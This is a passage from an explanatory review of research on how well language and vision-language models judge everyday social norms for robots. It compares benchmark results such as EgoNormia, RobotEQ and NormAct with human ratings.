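GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a typical error of 1.37 points on the five-point scale when used alone. GRACE's corrections reduced the error to 1.10, but only part of that improvement came from the explanations. A network that adjusted GPT-4o's scores without seeing any explanations reached 1.21, compared with 1.09 for GRACE on the same subset of the data. A small network that used only the scene's measurements, without a language model, also reached 1.21 on the full dataset. For these household scenes, networks trained on human ratings were more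 accurate than GPT-4o alone, and adding people's explanations reduced the error further.

The people who gave the reasons also gave the scores that GRACE was meant to predict. This is a sensible test for a robot that serves the person giving the explanation, but a weaker test of whether the corrected action would suit everyone else in the room.

GRACE was also poor at deciding when to ask. Its best classifiers reached only about 56% balanced accuracy at distinguishing scenes people agreed on from scenes they didn't, where guessing would give 50%. Human evaluators reached 45%. Doğan and colleagues partly blame the data, which had only about three raters per scene. On the older MANNERS-DB, with nearly fifteen per scene, the best classifier reached 64%. In a home, such errors would make the robot ask unnecessary questions and rely on the language model when people disagree. The researchers left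 tests on a real robot for future work.

More recent projects handle disagreement in different ways. Karpinski and colleagues average all the ratings of an image into one score for each action, while *StARS* is designed to predict what suits a particular person. If half an office welcomes vacuuming at lunchtime and the other half hates it, averaging produces a middling score that matches nobody's view.

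A robot may be unable to use an answer even if it asks the right person. GRACE's network recognizes seven kinds of reason: whether people are busy, whether the action is safe, which way the robot faces, how much space it has, what it can do, how close it is to people and how crowded the room is. An answer about ownership, such as "That's Tom's mug", doesn't fit any of them.

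## Do language models' norm judgments agree with people's?

In Doğan and colleagues' tests of GRACE, GPT-4o's unaided scores differed from people's ratings by 1.37 points on a five-point scale. Other researchers report that language models judge everyday norms more accurately than almost any individual person. Their studies used newer models, asked about people's behavior instead of a robot's, and defined accuracy in a way that favors a model over a person.

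In nearly all of this research, the model is given a written description of the situation, so the scores measure knowledge of norms but not the ability of a robot to perceive a situation or act in it.

### Predicting an average

Strimling and colleagues found a very close match between language models' and people's norm judgments. In January 2023, 555 Americans rated the study's combinations of behavior and situation from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The participants were recruited online and balanced by gender, age, politics and education.

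The models had a different task. The researchers asked them to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated a behavior, such as crying on a bus, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places without explanation. They asked five times for each combination and averaged the answers. The researchers tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three other models that August.

| Model | R² | Mean absolute error | People outperformed | People outperformed, whole-number answers |
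|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column shows the results after the researchers rounded the models' estimates to make the comparison fairer, since people could only answer in whole numbers. With rounding, GPT-4.5 beat 553 of the 555 participants. The paper's abstract gives the unrounded result for GPT-4.5 but rounded results for the other three models, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look a little larger than it was.

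Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's estimates and people's averages, whether the estimates are too high or too low. R² here is the square of the correlation. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well people's averages could be reconstructed from the model's estimates with a straight line. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, as these invented ratings for a shared kitchen show:

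| Behavior | People's average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink from a colleague's mug | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Leave a dirty mug in the sink | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Sing while washing up | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Make coffee for everyone | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Model A is always 2 points too high, so its mean absolute error is 2. But subtracting 2 from each estimate gives people's averages exactly, so its R² is 1. Model B is off by 1 point each time, so its mean absolute error is 1. Its R² is the squared correlation between its estimates and people's averages. Both columns have a mean of 4. People's distances from that mean are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and Model B's are −2, −2, 2 and 2. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the products gives 16. Dividing by √(20 × 16), where 20 and 16 are the sums of the squared distances, gives a correlation of 0.89, and squaring that gives an R² of 0.80.

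The right measure depends on how the robot uses the ratings. A robot that picks the most acceptable of several options only needs them in the right order, so Model A would work perfectly. A robot that does anything rated 5 or higher would leave dirty mugs in the sink if it used Model A's ratings, so Model B would be better. Similarly, GPT-5 has a higher R² than GPT-4.5 but a larger error, though the two differ much less than Models A and B do.

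### Mistakes in common

Reading in church produced some of the models' largest errors. People rated it about 6.5 on average, but GPT-4.5's rating was 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4's was also about 4 points too low and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 1.5 points too low, whereas GPT-5's was 1.6 points too high. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people pictured a congregation reading hymns or scripture, and that the models' ratings fit someone reading a book of their own. If so, the disagreement is about what "reading in church" describes, and a robot that could see what people were reading would have less trouble judging it.

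The disagreement about mumbling at the movies is harder to dismiss. People gave it an average rating of 4.00, and all four models rated it between 2 and 3 points lower. The models may have rated it low because mumbling usually sounds like a fault, though in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. All four models also overestimated how acceptable kissing at the movies is, perhaps because fiction often depicts it and seldom mentions the people sitting nearby. The researchers present these explanations as speculation.

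Strimling and colleagues correlated the models' errors across all 555 combinations to see how much they overlapped. The correlations ranged from 0.29, between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, between GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call the errors highly correlated, which is too strong for the lower end of that range. Still, a team that has one company's model check another's plans should expect the checker to miss some of the same violations, though it would catch others. The other models did not share GPT-4.5's worst error, which was to score waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02 when people gave it 7.72. They came within about a point of the human average.

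### Is the model better than a person?

The claim that GPT-4.5 outperformed all 555 participants means that its answers were closer to the average human judgment than any participant's were, as *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), an admiring blog post about the study, explains. But the participants gave their own ratings while the models predicted the average, so any real difference of opinion among the participants counts as error on their part.

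Suppose five of the ten colleagues who share a kitchen rate borrowing somebody's mug at 3 and the other five rate it at 7, so the average is 5. Measured against that average, a model that answers 5 has no error, while each colleague is off by 2 points despite reporting their own opinion accurately.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how far individual ratings fall from the average. Each human average is based on about 40 ratings and has a typical standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.32. Multiplying that by √40 gives the standard deviation, or spread, of the individual ratings, which is about 2 points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a typical rating is about 1.6 points from the average, more than twice GPT-4.5's error. A participant who knew exactly what other Americans think could therefore still score worse than the model, because participants gave their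 own opinions.

Strimling and colleagues argue that people's ratings estimate the same thing as the models' answers, because a judgment of appropriateness is more a report of a shared standard, as the person perceives it, than a personal preference. They cite research showing that people try to infer others' attitudes when making social judgments. The argument is partly convincing, since someone who hates headphones can still see that wearing them on a bus is fine. But the labels on the rating scale described the behavior as appropriate or inappropriate, without mentioning what others think. Participants could therefore give their own opinion, while the models had to give what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, a belief about what other people consider right. The researchers list this mismatch as a limitation and suggest giving people the same task as the models.

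*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, had 320 people and six models estimate the population average for the same 555 combinations. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the earlier mismatch can't explain all of their advantage. People often gave extreme answers, treating a behavior as simply right or wrong even when asked about an average. The new result is more modest than the old one, because beating the average person is easier than beating everyone.

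In the same study, people's mistakes differed from person to person, so averaging many people's estimates largely canceled the mistakes out. Averaging several models helped little because their mistakes were alike. Combinations of people and models were more accurate than either alone.

Newer models do not always outperform nearly all individuals. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings of 150 combinations of behavior and situation from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Within a society, the models' estimates still tracked people's average ratings well, with mean correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But the share of individuals they outperformed, averaged over the societies, ranged from 46% for GPT-5.4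 to 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 outperformed 55%, compared with 99.1% of the Americans in the earlier study.

The two studies cover different countries and use different behaviors, rating scales and participants, so the drop has no single explanation. Part of it comes from calibration, meaning how closely the models' ratings match people's in value. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, all four models rated behavior as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. Their ratings also varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely across situations as people's average ratings did. Like Model A's constant surplus, both differences increase the absolute error without changing the correlation.

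### When a robot does it

Judgments about how people should behave may not carry over to robots. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave five language models the material from three published studies of how people judge robots, which had 186, 126 and 239 participants. The strongest model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the design of the comparison and the kinds of mistakes it exposed remain relevant.

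One study showed people 16 videos of a robot in a difficult or awkward moment. In one, it throws a box off a table while trying to pick it up. In another, it drives between two people talking, and they have to step back. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the robot should apologize, explain its behavior, state what is happening, announce its next action, ask for help or carry on without comment. The models received a short description of each video and rated one response at a time.

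The other two studies came from Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who had asked people about brief stories in which a robot or a person does something. In one story, a nurse is looking after an older man with high blood pressure. He asks for a second cup of coffee, and the nurse gives him tea. People rated how desirable and how intentional each behavior was, from −5 to 5, and how surprising it was, from 0 to 7.

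Wachowiak and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which only compares the order of two sets of ratings. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. These are the averages for the videos and for the stories that people judged alike whoever the actor was:

| Model | What the robot should say or do next | How people see a behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
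| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-2, larger version | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA-2, smaller version | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, base version | none (always the same score) | −0.08 |

GPT-4 was unlikely to be repeating answers from its training data. The data on communication were still unpublished when the researchers ran the test, and rewording de Graaf and Malle's stories lowered GPT-4's average correlation only to 0.81. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step made its match with people's answers worse in all three comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.24. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps less with questions that people answer by intuition.

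The weakness of relying on order alone is clearest when the robot's response is to state what is happening. GPT-4's ratings for this response had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, its second best for any response. Yet for this response and for announcing the next action, its ratings averaged 1.8 points higher than people's on a scale that spans 4 points. It gave a 4 to many situations that people rated between 1 and 3. A robot that spoke whenever the score reached 4 would narrate nearly everything it did.

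GPT-4 also rated the robots' actions as 1.3 points more desirable than people did, particularly where people had mixed feelings, as when a robot tutor gives a student an A that lets her pass the semester. Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite in newer models, which rated behavior more strictly than people did. The two studies used different questions and different models, so it's unclear which difference matters more. In either case, an engineer cannot fix the bias by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

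### Does the word "robot" change the answer?

People had judged the stories in that table similarly for robots and humans, so a model could score well on them without considering who was acting. De Graaf and Malle had also published a set of behaviors that people judged differently depending on the actor. For these, Wachowiak and colleagues had the models rate the robot and human versions of each story separately, then compared the difference between the two ratings with the difference in people's ratings. If people rate an action 1 for a robot and 3 for a human, the difference is −2. A model that rates both versions 3 has a difference of 0, even though its rating of the human version matches people's.

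GPT-4's differences correlated moderately with people's for how intentional a behavior seemed (0.64). The correlations for desirability (0.20) and surprise (0.03) were not statistically significant. The models tended to give the same score regardless of who acted. Differences are harder to predict than single ratings because they combine the errors in both ratings, so somewhat lower correlations were expected. Even so, GPT-4's correlation for surprise was 0.86 in the other robot stories and only 0.03 here, which suggests that it mostly judged both kinds of actor the same way.

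How much this matters depends on how far norms for machines differ from norms for people. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested this difference. In one experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom judged eleven ways of dividing £10 between a giver and a recipient. About half read that a person had made the decision, and the rest read that the person had delegated it to a language model. Participants earned a bonus if they chose the same answer as most others in their group. This method, the Krupka–Weber task, measures what people think others consider appropriate, so it avoids the mismatch in the 555-person study.

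People judged the machine's offers less appropriate than a human's, although the most common answer stayed the same. In a second experiment, the recipient could turn the offer down. People considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than from a person, but they did not object more when a machine rejected one. The norms for machines and people therefore overlap a good deal, but the differences depend on the machine's role. By analogy, people might resent a robot less for refusing to hand over Tom's mug than for sharing out the biscuits badly, but this is a guess because nobody in these experiments dealt with a robot.

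### From descriptions to video

Wachowiak and colleagues also repeated the communication study with the original videos, using a February 2024 version of GPT-4 that accepted images. The model received about one frame every three seconds, an average of eight per video, and a transcript of anything people or the robot said. The researchers checked that a person could still follow what was going on.

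The average correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.82 in the text-only test to 0.57 in the test with images. Some of the drop may come from a change of model, because the text-only test used the older GPT-4 from June 2023. But the model with images also often misread the scenes. When the researchers asked it to describe the videos, it got only half of them right. It mistook an empty box for a successful grasp, and in another case it failed to mention that people had to step aside for the robot. That omission left it little basis for recommending an apology, even if it knew when one was appropriate.

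### An average and a particular kitchen

A robot new to an office has no experience there to draw on, so a good estimate of what most people would accept is a sensible starting point. Language models may be well suited to providing that estimate. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that a model condenses the contributions of many writers and comes to represent the average contributor.

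A robot, however, serves only a few individuals. If the rough estimate from the American ratings is right, even a perfect prediction of the average would miss the typical person's opinion by about 1.6 points out of 9. The error also varies between groups. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, models' answers were closer to those of younger and higher-income people. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that people agreed less about scenarios set within a single country than about those that crossed borders, so naming the country is not enough to predict an individual's opinion. In the mug dataset of Abrams and colleagues, people also sometimes disagreed about which object to hand over.

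The scenarios also leave out most details of the particular setting. "Drink water at a job interview" includes a behavior and a place, but not whose glass it is. A similar score for borrowing a mug at work would be the same whether the mug belonged to Priya, who likes lending hers, or Tom, who doesn't. The score also wouldn't tell the robot what happens if it gets the answer wrong. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, use the term "metanorms" for expectations about who will enforce a norm and how. Tom, for example, might sigh or make a formal complaint.

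Strimling and colleagues averaged five answers, but a robot about to move its arm may rely on just one, which may be less reliable. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* summarizes a study of chatbots from before 2025 in which Google's Gemini occasionally rated the same action as the best choice in one run and the worst in another.

An average alone can still give a robot some information about disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 9, an average of 0.5 means that at most one person in ten gave a rating of 5 or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. An average of 4.5 might mean that everybody gave a middling rating, or that half the people chose 0 and the other half 9. A robot could therefore act on scores near either end of the scale and ask somebody about those in the middle, where a human answer would add most to the model's. This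 only works if the model's extreme scores are right. All four models in the 2025 study rated mumbling at the movies below 2, so a robot usher following this rule would quiet people whom the rest of the audience would have tolerated.

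## Can vision-language models tell from a camera image which norm applies?

GPT-4 matched people's judgments less well when Wachowiak and colleagues gave it video frames instead of written descriptions. A robot has to work from frames like these, without being told that the person at the counter is a guest or that the blue mug is Tom's. It has to get such facts from the image or act without knowing them.

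### From pixels to a norm

A vision-language model has to complete four steps to get from a camera image to a norm. It has to detect the people and objects in view, and infer what the people are doing, what their roles are and who owns what. It then has to select the facts that bear on how to behave and choose the norm that fits them. The model can make a mistake at any step, and it may do all four in a single pass, with no separate stages for an engineer to inspect.

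In the same office kitchen, a woman at the sink, with the tap running and a sponge in her hand, asks the robot for a mug. On the counter are a clean white mug, Tom's clean blue mug and a white mug with coffee dregs in it, which is the one she wants to wash.

| Step | Error | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect people and objects | Misses the dregs | Passes whichever white mug is nearer |
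| Infer activity, roles and ownership | Concludes that she is about to make coffee | Passes the clean white mug |
| Select the facts that matter | Treats Tom's name as the only relevant fact | Avoids Tom's mug and passes the clean white one |
| Choose the norm | Applies "don't hand people dirty things" | Passes the clean white mug |

Most of these errors lead the robot to hand her the same clean mug, and if it misses the dregs, it might even hand her the right mug by luck. An engineer who knows only which mug the robot handed over can't tell whether it needs a better camera or better knowledge of norms.

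Some of the facts needed to tell which norm applies may not be in the image. *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark of norms from around the world, rates norms from 0 to 4 on how clearly an image can show them, where 0 means that the norm can't be detected by eye. "Don't use Tom's mug" would get a high rating if the mug has his name on it, and 0 if people in the office know it's his only from memory.

### Conflicting norms in first-person video

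*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests all four steps at once. Its 1,853 questions are about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday video filmed by people wearing cameras. The norms fall into seven categories: safety, privacy, proxemics (how much space to leave people), politeness, cooperation, coordination, and communication, which includes making one's intentions clear. The questions focus on situations where these norms conflict.

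For each clip, Rezaei and colleagues ask the model to pick the best of five actions (one of which is "none") and then the best of five justifications. The model also lists every sensible action, even if it isn't the best. In one clip, a hiking partner has a boot stuck in mud. The options include stepping into the mud to help, which is cooperative, and keeping a distance while offering encouragement, which is polite. The correct answer is to get to dry ground first.

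A model wrote most of the options, changing details of each situation to produce plausible wrong answers. The researchers then filtered out questions that models could answer without the video, and two people checked each remaining question. All the annotators were in the United States.

These are the percentages of questions on which the action and the justification were both right:

| | No video | Written description | Video |
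|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1 | not reported | 53.7 |
| o4-mini | not reported | not reported | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | not reported |
| People | not reported | not reported | 92.4 |

The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are now out of date. Scores were already rising then, as the best in an earlier version of *EgoNormia* was 45%. On identifying the sensible actions, people scored 85.1% and models given video scored between 47% and 63%.

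Without video, every model in the table scored below 25.3%, the score for always choosing the same option. This is largely because the filter had removed the questions that models answered correctly without video.

The o3-mini result is more informative. Working only from descriptions written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, o3-mini slightly outscored GPT-4o, which had the video. Better reasoning evidently made up for not having the video. Rezaei and colleagues conclude from the lower scores with descriptions that language can't fully capture spatial relations, visible emotion and the like. But a single older model wrote all the descriptions, and it may have left out details that a better model would have included.

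### Reading the errors

To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the reasoning models wrote for 100 questions. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to perception. In the norm errors, models either accepted an action that wasn't sensible or gave the wrong norm priority. Priority errors made up the smallest share for GPT-4o, a larger share for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the largest share for people.

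The split between perception and norm reasoning depends on how one classifies misreading the situation. The researchers list it separately from perception, as one of the main causes of failures in norm reasoning. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift. In another, o3-mini mistook housework for entertainment and overlooked that the women in the clip needed help. Both are errors in inferring the activity, like concluding that the woman at the sink wants coffee, and one could reasonably attribute the first to perception. A model's written reasoning also may not reliably show how it reached its answer.

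Some apparent model errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review EgoNormia's answers, and the reviewers often disagreed, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer is to rake up the clippings, but Li and colleagues' annotators wrote that the person should finish the current strip.

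In their own benchmark, the model has to propose actions rather than choose from a list, and support each with visible facts and reasons. A program compares the result with human annotations of 190 clips. It scores the actions, the facts and the links between them separately, then takes the cube root of the three scores' product. This penalizes a single low score more than an ordinary average would. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas their average is 0.63.

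GPT-5.2 had the best result of the twelve models, with 0.42 for facts, 0.38 for support and 0.37 for actions. Most of the others also scored highest on facts and lowest on actions, which fits the view that models recognize more than they can use to choose an action. The absolute scores mean little, though. Three people who each gave one action per clip for 30 of the clips averaged 0.257 against the reference actions, lower than any model's average on the full set. Li and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison of people and models. Trained annotators agreed more about the visible facts (0.82) than about the action to choose (0.61), so a low score can just mean that the model proposed a different reasonable action.

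Seeing an action correctly can also mislead a model. *EgoGapBench* (2026) ran a pilot on 543 EgoNormia questions, adding to each an option that described an action visible in the clip. Models chose this option much more often than a random extra action, and their accuracy fell. A robot that learned norms only by watching people could be misled in a similar way.

### Same norm, different view

A cleaner test of vision keeps the norm fixed and changes only how the model receives the scene. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* does this with 30 short stories about five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and keeping one's place in line. GPT-4o wrote each story and turned it into a four-panel comic strip. Five models then answered the same eight questions about both versions, including what the norm was, whether anyone broke it and whether a bystander scolded the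 offender.

The models averaged 95% on the text and 84% on the comics. GPT-4o did best on both (98.75% and 92.5%), and Llama 4 Maverick did worst (92% and 76.7%). A model that identifies the norm from the text but not from the comic evidently has that knowledge, so the lower scores on the comics must come from the pictures or from how the model interprets them.

Some of the pictures were unclear. The researchers suspect that offering a seat and praising someone were hard to draw, and a few strips could plausibly tell a different story. Two outside readers provide a rough check. Each answered 48 questions per version about a single norm. Together they matched the researchers' answers on 95 of 96 questions for the text and 92 of 96 for the comics, a drop of about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for the models. Unclear drawings probably explain some, but not most, of the models' drop.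 However, neither reader judged the comics about offering a seat, which seemed the hardest for the models.

These models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the norms were easy, except in the stories where a bystander punishes others for failing to punish the offender. Median accuracy on those stories was 75% across text and comics, so the models had trouble with the norm itself as well as with the images.

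*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well vision-language models understand what a robot sees as it moves among pedestrians. The questions cover 60 short scenes from recordings of robots that people steered around a university campus. They ask where each person was, how they moved, and how they and the robot were interacting. At least five people answered each question, and a model's score is the chance that its answer matches that of a randomly chosen respondent. If three out of five people say "left", a model that answers "left" scores 0.6.

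| | Where people are | How they move | How they interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Average person | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The rules used only pedestrians' tracked positions. The models received the same positions as numbered circles drawn on the camera images and on an overhead map. The models therefore had much less to detect in the images themselves, but the simple rules still outperformed every model.

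The social answers depended partly on how well the models judged people's positions and movements. GPT-4o scored 0.47 on interactions when the prompt included its own earlier answers about position and movement, and 0.35 when it did not. Munje and colleagues also found that better spatial judgments led to better social ones. But locating people well is not enough, since GPT-4o was slightly better than the other two models at locating people and far worse at judging interactions.

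Adding an image does not always help. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model specialized for robots, on real interactions between people and a robot. Adding a video frame improved the model's results on one task and worsened them on another. The model was better than GPT-4o-mini at detecting a robot's errors and competence but worse at detailed social judgments. The two models differ in many ways, so specialization for robots may not explain the difference in their results.

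### Judging a robot's own options

In EgoNormia, a person wears the camera, and a sensible next step for a hiker may not suit a robot. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) instead showed models a scene from a robot's viewpoint and asked whether a particular action by the robot would be proper. The benchmark has 1,812 generated images, 223 real photographs and 3,171 actions to judge. At least three annotators labeled each action, and the majority label was taken as the correct answer.

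GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models, with an average of 73.9 compared with 89.6 for people. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing proper and improper actions. A model that called everything proper would be right 63% of the time but would score about 39. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5. Newer versions did not always score higher than older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly below Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

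Much of the gap between models and people comes from the generated images, where GPT-5.5 trailed people by 20 points, compared with 11 on the photographs. A small model specialized in locating things in images scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the photographs, which makes rankings from so few scenes unreliable. The annotators all had advanced degrees and backgrounds in AI, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked cultural diversity.

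In one of their tests, removing the image lowered the scores of both people and models. In another, distorting the image lowered the scores of nearly all the models they tried, especially when the distortion imitated a fisheye lens, which bends the picture and cuts off part of the view. The norms and questions stayed the same, so the changes to the image caused the drop. The follow-up, *RobotEQ-Video*, includes a prompt that gives only the wording of each action, which can show how well a model does using general norms without any information about the scene.

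Fang and colleagues tested whether supplying norms helps by retrieving short documents on robot etiquette and personal space and adding them to the prompt. This raised the score of Doubao, a ByteDance model, from 60.3 to 69.2 on the generated images, and several small open models also improved. The scores of GPT-5.5 (72.4 to 72.2) and Claude 4.6 (72.0 to 72.2) barely changed.

Rezaei and colleagues had found a clear gain from retrieval with the older GPT-4o. Their program looked up the five EgoNormia entries whose situations most resembled the current one and added them to the prompt. This raised the score from 39.8% to 49.2% on questions held back for the test, while entries chosen at random raised it only to 41.3%, so the entries' relevance mattered. With retrieval, GPT-4o got slightly worse at listing all the sensible actions. On footage from robots, retrieval raised the score from 1 to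 5 out of 11, compared with 8 for people, but with so few questions this result is only suggestive.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that GPT-4o lacked norm knowledge that newer models already have. But worked examples from similar situations may also be more useful than general guidance for any model. In NormAct, describing the relevant objects helped a recent model more than general norms did, and a model that Zhao and colleagues trained to name the norm from the image was right in only 67.3% of scenes.

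Some of GPT-5.5's remaining mistakes look like poor social judgment. When children reached for dangerous drugs in a pharmacy, it approved of blocking their hands with the robot's body, but the annotators preferred something gentler. When a couple fell silent during counseling, it rejected every helpful action and had the robot stay still, but the annotators thought it proper to get tissues ready. In both scenes, the model's explanation described the basic situation correctly.

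In other cases, the cause of the error is unclear. At an event with a photographer, GPT-5.5 chose a distant path to keep the robot out of everyone's way, but the path ran through the photographer's shot. The model may have misjudged what the camera would capture, or it may have considered only distance. A test that records only the chosen path can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A trash barrel in a café

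Bu, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, recorded how people responded to a robot made from a trash barrel on a motorized base with a camera. It circled a university café at lunchtime on five days. A researcher posing as a student steered it with a joystick and sometimes deliberately had it intrude on people by approaching them from behind or interrupting their conversations.

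The robot made 106 approaches. In 42 of them somebody threw trash into it, and in the other 64 it left because people showed no interest. People typically glanced at it from about 1.2 meters away. Some waved, while others looked away or carried on. If the robot missed a dismissive look and kept coming, people tended to repeat the signal more strongly.

No model controlled the robot. The researchers later ran recordings of 30 encounters through a two-stage system. A simple detector picked out moments when somebody glanced at the robot or the robot came close to somebody. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a log of the person's behavior and chose whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing for a clearer signal. The detector cut the number of clips sent to the model from 487 to 129.

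An expert who had helped label the original data judged the results. For 108 clips with glances, 60% of the logs were accurate, but about 74% of the chosen actions were appropriate, so in at least 15 clips the model chose an appropriate action despite an inaccurate log. Most of the inaccurate logs came from errors in perception, where the model missed cues or reported behavior that never happened. Many of these errors didn't affect the choice of action. For example, a missed glance matters little if the person has obviously turned away.

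The task was also easy to score well on, because there were only three actions and probing counted as correct whenever the scene was ambiguous. Bu and colleagues had no simple baseline for the choice of action, so it's unclear how much of the 74% came from the model's social judgment. A slow robot in a café can also recover from missing a person's look, because the person will probably look at it again.

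## Do robots run by these models follow norms nobody has stated?

The model in the café study only had to judge whether people wanted the robot near them. A robot on an errand isn't asked about norms at all. Someone who asks it to mop the floor won't add that it should put the mop back afterward. In NormAct, Zhao and colleagues examined whether models follow norms like this one when the instruction mentions only the errand.

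### Eleven errands

NormAct has eleven kinds of errand, with 50 simulated scenes for each. Every scene shows evidence that a norm applies, such as a line of people at a pickup point, and the robot can reach its goal by either following the norm or breaking it. Following the norm requires a different action, such as waiting or asking permission, so a polite explanation alone gets no credit. The researchers also checked that each scene has at least one sequence of actions that satisfies both the goal and the norm.

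The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each received a first-person image, a copy with the objects numbered, the errand, and a menu of 18 actions that included knocking on a door, speaking to someone and doing nothing. The simulator carried out the plan, and the model could look again and continue for up to three rounds. Separate checks then scored whether the goal was met and whether the norm was followed.

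In 1,650 trials, the plans reached the goal 67.4% of the time, complied with the norm 24.7% of the time and did both 20.3% of the time. About three in ten of the plans that reached the goal also complied with the norm. In 779 trials, nearly half, the plan reached the goal but broke the norm.

Zhao and colleagues then ran the same scenes with a general reminder in the prompt, and again with the exact rule. The first three columns give the percentage of trials in which the plans complied. The last gives the percentage in which they complied and reached the goal.

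| Norm | No hint | General reminder | Rule stated | Rule stated, goal also reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at the crosswalk | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 29.3 |
| Wait in line | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 42.7 |
| Speak to a person before taking the toy near them | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Walk up to people before talking to them | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
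| Turn off a running faucet | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 38.7 |
| Put the mop back | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Wash the dish after eating | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| Stay out of someone's bedroom | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 47.3 |
| Don't help yourself to a friend's drinks | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 59.3 |
| Offer an older relative the seat first | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| All errands | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 | 50.6 |

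The general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules," names only a broad category. It contains no rule that a model could learn from, yet it raised compliance from 24.7% to 43.9%. The models must therefore have already known some of the norms they broke without the reminder. This is the clearest evidence in NormAct of a gap between knowing a norm and acting on it.

The mop and dish norms had the worst results, with no compliant plan in 300 trials. Both require extra work after the robot has reached its goal, so a planner that stops at that point breaks them every time. The road-crossing plans failed in a different way. Stating the rule hardly changed the result, so the planner probably had some problem other than not knowing about the crosswalk, such as trouble choosing a route.

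Some of the norms are debatable. In the bedroom errand, a friend asks for help finding his ball, which is visible through an open bedroom door. The robot may point it out, but going in to fetch it counts as a violation. Plenty of people would fetch it if a friend asked for help. Zhao and colleagues report no scores for people, so it's unclear how far 24.7% is below what people would typically score.

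### One scene, six prompts

In another errand, the robot is lost and looking for somewhere to eat. Two people nearby are deep in conversation and a third is standing alone, so the considerate choice is to ask the third. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt with Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached the most goals without a hint. The second column shows what each version adds in this scene, and the scores are percentages for all 550 scenes.

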